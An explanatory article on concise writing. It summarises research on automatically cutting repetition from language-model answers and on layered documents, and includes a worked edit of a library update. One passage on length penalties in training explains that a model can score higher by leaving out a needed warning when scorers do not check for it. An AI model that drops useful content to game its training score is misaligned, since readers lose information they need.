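Their first method failed this test. It made a language model more likely to stop when the answer was already long and the next word was uncertain. It removed 20% to 34% of the text on test questions and passed quality checks the researchers had set in advance. But they proved that it could only shorten answers by ending them early. In the 17 answers they examined from one model, the method made eight cuts, seven of them in the middle of a sentence. It removed 56 sentences that contained new information and kept all 12 repetitive ones.

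Their second method, ELIDE, removes sentences from inside an answer:

1. When the model finishes a sentence, the software looks for similar sentences that the reader has already seen.
2. If it finds a close match, a second model checks whether the two most similar sentences imply the new one.
3. If they do, the software hides the new sentence, unless an exception applies, such as a new name or number.

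The first model still has the hidden sentence in its context, so hiding it doesn't change the rest of the answer. In one good cut, ELIDE hid "Use a comfortable mattress and pillow" because the answer had already recommended comfortable bedding and pillows.

ELIDE removed just under 3% of the text from 2,010 answers and kept more content than stopping early did. All the automatic measures looked good, but when the researchers read 936 of the cuts, they judged that 59% had harmed the answer.

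| What ELIDE hid | Why it looked repetitive | What the reader lost |
|---|---|---|
| "It is a unisex name", in a list of names | The same sentence had followed another name | Which other names are unisex |
| "The chemical symbol for sodium is Na" | It resembled the question | The answer |
| A repeated chorus | It matched an earlier chorus | Part of the song |

Another AI judge rated the missing information as recoverable by readers in about nine in ten of the harmful cases. Making ELIDE stricter about what counted as implied didn't help either, because two identical sentences imply each other even when they describe different names.

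A revised version compares a sentence in a list item only with other sentences in the same item, and leaves songs and scripts alone. On new questions, about one in ten of the cuts that the researchers read were harmful (37 of 363). The revised version removed only about 1% of the text in the larger of the two new tests. At that rate, it would save the reader of a 3,000-word report about seven seconds.

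Alyosify and colleagues used small models and judged the cuts themselves. Larger models may be better at spotting repetition, and longer documents may have more to remove. Only 2% to 6% of sentences in ordinary answers restated something, but 12.5% did when the researchers allowed much longer answers. Most of the excess in a short chatbot answer is therefore probably extra points rather than repetition, and software can't decide whether to keep those points without knowing what the reader wants.

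### What does "be concise" do?

Some AI systems have a setting for answer length, and anyone can type "be concise". In Alyosify and colleagues' tests, this instruction shortened answers by 36% to 50%, far more than ELIDE did. But the models wrote different answers with less information instead of removing repetition from the original ones. That is fine for readers who wanted less information, but those who needed all of it may not notice what is missing.

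A length penalty in training has a similar limit. Suppose the penalty is *λ* per word and a sentence has *k* words. The model gains by including it only if

increase in score from the sentence > *λk*

With a length penalty of *λ* per word, a 12-word warning lowers an answer's score by 12*λ*. If the people or software scoring the answer don't check for the warning, the model scores higher by leaving it out. Scoring answers by whether readers can use them correctly would create an incentive to keep it.

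Pressure to save words can also make each remaining word harder to read, as when the small Qwen model learned to drop "that". *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (Säuberli, Jepifanova et al., 2026) steered a model towards words that people read quickly. The stories steered this way tended to have more words, but the words were shorter and more common. In an eye-tracking test, 24 readers spent less time on each word of these stories and found them easier.

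A request that names the reader and the decision gives the model more information about what to include than a word limit does. For example, "Tell the councillors what the repair will cost and what could change that figure" makes it clear that the answer should include a warning about the price of steel.

### Cutting a paragraph from 121 words to 52

People often make text longer when they try to improve it. In an experiment by Gabrielle Adams and colleagues, described in Behavioral Scientist, participants summarised an article and then edited their summaries to capture its ideas better. Most of them (83%) added words.

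Here is an invented update for councillors who have to decide a library's opening hours:

> This update sets out the results of the recent Sunday opening trial at Hill Street library. It is important to note that the trial took place over six weeks, from 3 May to 7 June. During this period, an average of 140 people visited each Sunday, compared with 95 on a typical Monday. In other words, Sundays were busier than Mondays. Visitor numbers may, of course, vary depending on a range of factors. The central library closed for repairs after two weeks, so some of its visitors may have come here instead. Taking all of the above into account, we recommend opening on Sundays and closing on Mondays from September. Overall, the trial suggests that Sundays attract more visitors than Mondays.

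An editor could reduce it to this:

> We recommend opening Hill Street library on Sundays and closing on Mondays from September. In a six-week trial, an average of 140 people visited each Sunday, compared with 95 on a typical Monday. The central library closed for repairs two weeks into the trial, so some of its visitors may have come to Hill Street instead.

| Removed phrase | Type |
|---|---|
| "This update sets out the results of…" | Announcement |
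| "It is important to note that" | Announcement |
| "from 3 May to 7 June" | Needed context for the library's records, but not for this decision |
| "During this period" | Repetition |
| "In other words, Sundays were busier than Mondays" | Repetition |
| "Visitor numbers may, of course, vary depending on a range of factors" | Empty qualification |
| "Taking all of the above into account" | Announcement |
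| "Overall, the trial suggests that Sundays attract more visitors than Mondays" | Repetition |

The edit saves each reader about 17 seconds. If it takes the editor two minutes, it saves time overall once eight people read the paragraph. A councillor who reads only the first sentence now also learns what the library wants to do.

Deleting the last sentence would bring the paragraph down to 33 words, but the councillors would then see 140 visitors against 95 and have no reason to suspect that some of the 140 normally use another library. Both this sentence and the empty qualification about visitor numbers contain "may", so an editor who deletes every hedge would lose both. This one is worth keeping because it gives a specific reason to doubt the figure.

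The shorter version also makes it easier to see that the text doesn't say how many people came on the first two Sundays, before the central library closed. The councillors need that figure, so it would be worth the extra words.

### When a longer document is better

Newcomers often need the explanations that experts skip. In *Beyond Readability*, researchers expanded a patient's visit notes from 326 words to 1,219 to make them more coherent for people without medical training. Readers of the long version remembered more than readers of the original, even when the original came with dictionary definitions. The extra text would take about three and a half minutes to read. However, the same approach brought no reliable gain with a document about a clinical trial.

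Records need details that most readers don't want, because nobody knows in advance which will matter. If someone later asks whether good weather explained the busy Sundays at Hill Street, they will need the dates that the editor removed. People may also want more detail than a short version gives. In Emanuel and colleagues' trial, 14.5% of those who read the short consent form wanted more information about the study's procedures, compared with 2.9% of those who read the original.

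Some repetition is useful too. People usually remember a point better if they see it again after a gap, so a training manual can reasonably mention the emergency stop button in several chapters. There is much less reason to repeat a point in a two-page memo.

### Putting the details underneath

A layered document is meant to serve both kinds of reader. It puts a short version on top and the full text underneath or behind a link, as a scientific paper does with its abstract.

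This can work well when the top layer is in plain view. In another Behavioural Insights Team trial, 1,812 people looked at an online shop's checkout page. Those who saw a summary of four key terms in question-and-answer form got about 4.6 of eight questions right, compared with 3.4 for those who saw only a link to the full terms. Most of the gain came from questions about the four terms in the summary. Those who saw the summary did no worse on questions about the other terms, and about as many opened the full text.

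Layers can also hide content. A later trial with 1,867 people put the key points of a privacy policy under seven headings that readers had to click. Those readers scored 4% lower than people who saw an ordinary paragraph, though the difference could be due to chance. Each click takes effort, and a skimmer can't tell whether the text is worth reading before opening it.

McDonald and colleagues found a clearer loss of accuracy with layered policies. They asked readers whether a company could use their phone numbers for telemarketing, which the short top layer often didn't mention. Only 28% of people with layered policies answered correctly, compared with about 35% of people who read the same three companies' full policies. Those with layered policies finished faster, in 5.7 minutes instead of about 7, and rated their policies easier to understand than readers of the other formats did.

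Few of them seem to have gone beyond the first page. Emanuel and colleagues similarly report that when researchers attach a short summary to a consent form, participants routinely ignore the full form. A writer should therefore assume that many people will read only the top layer, and include in it anything that could change their decision. The dates of the library trial can go underneath, but the central library's closure has to stay at the top.
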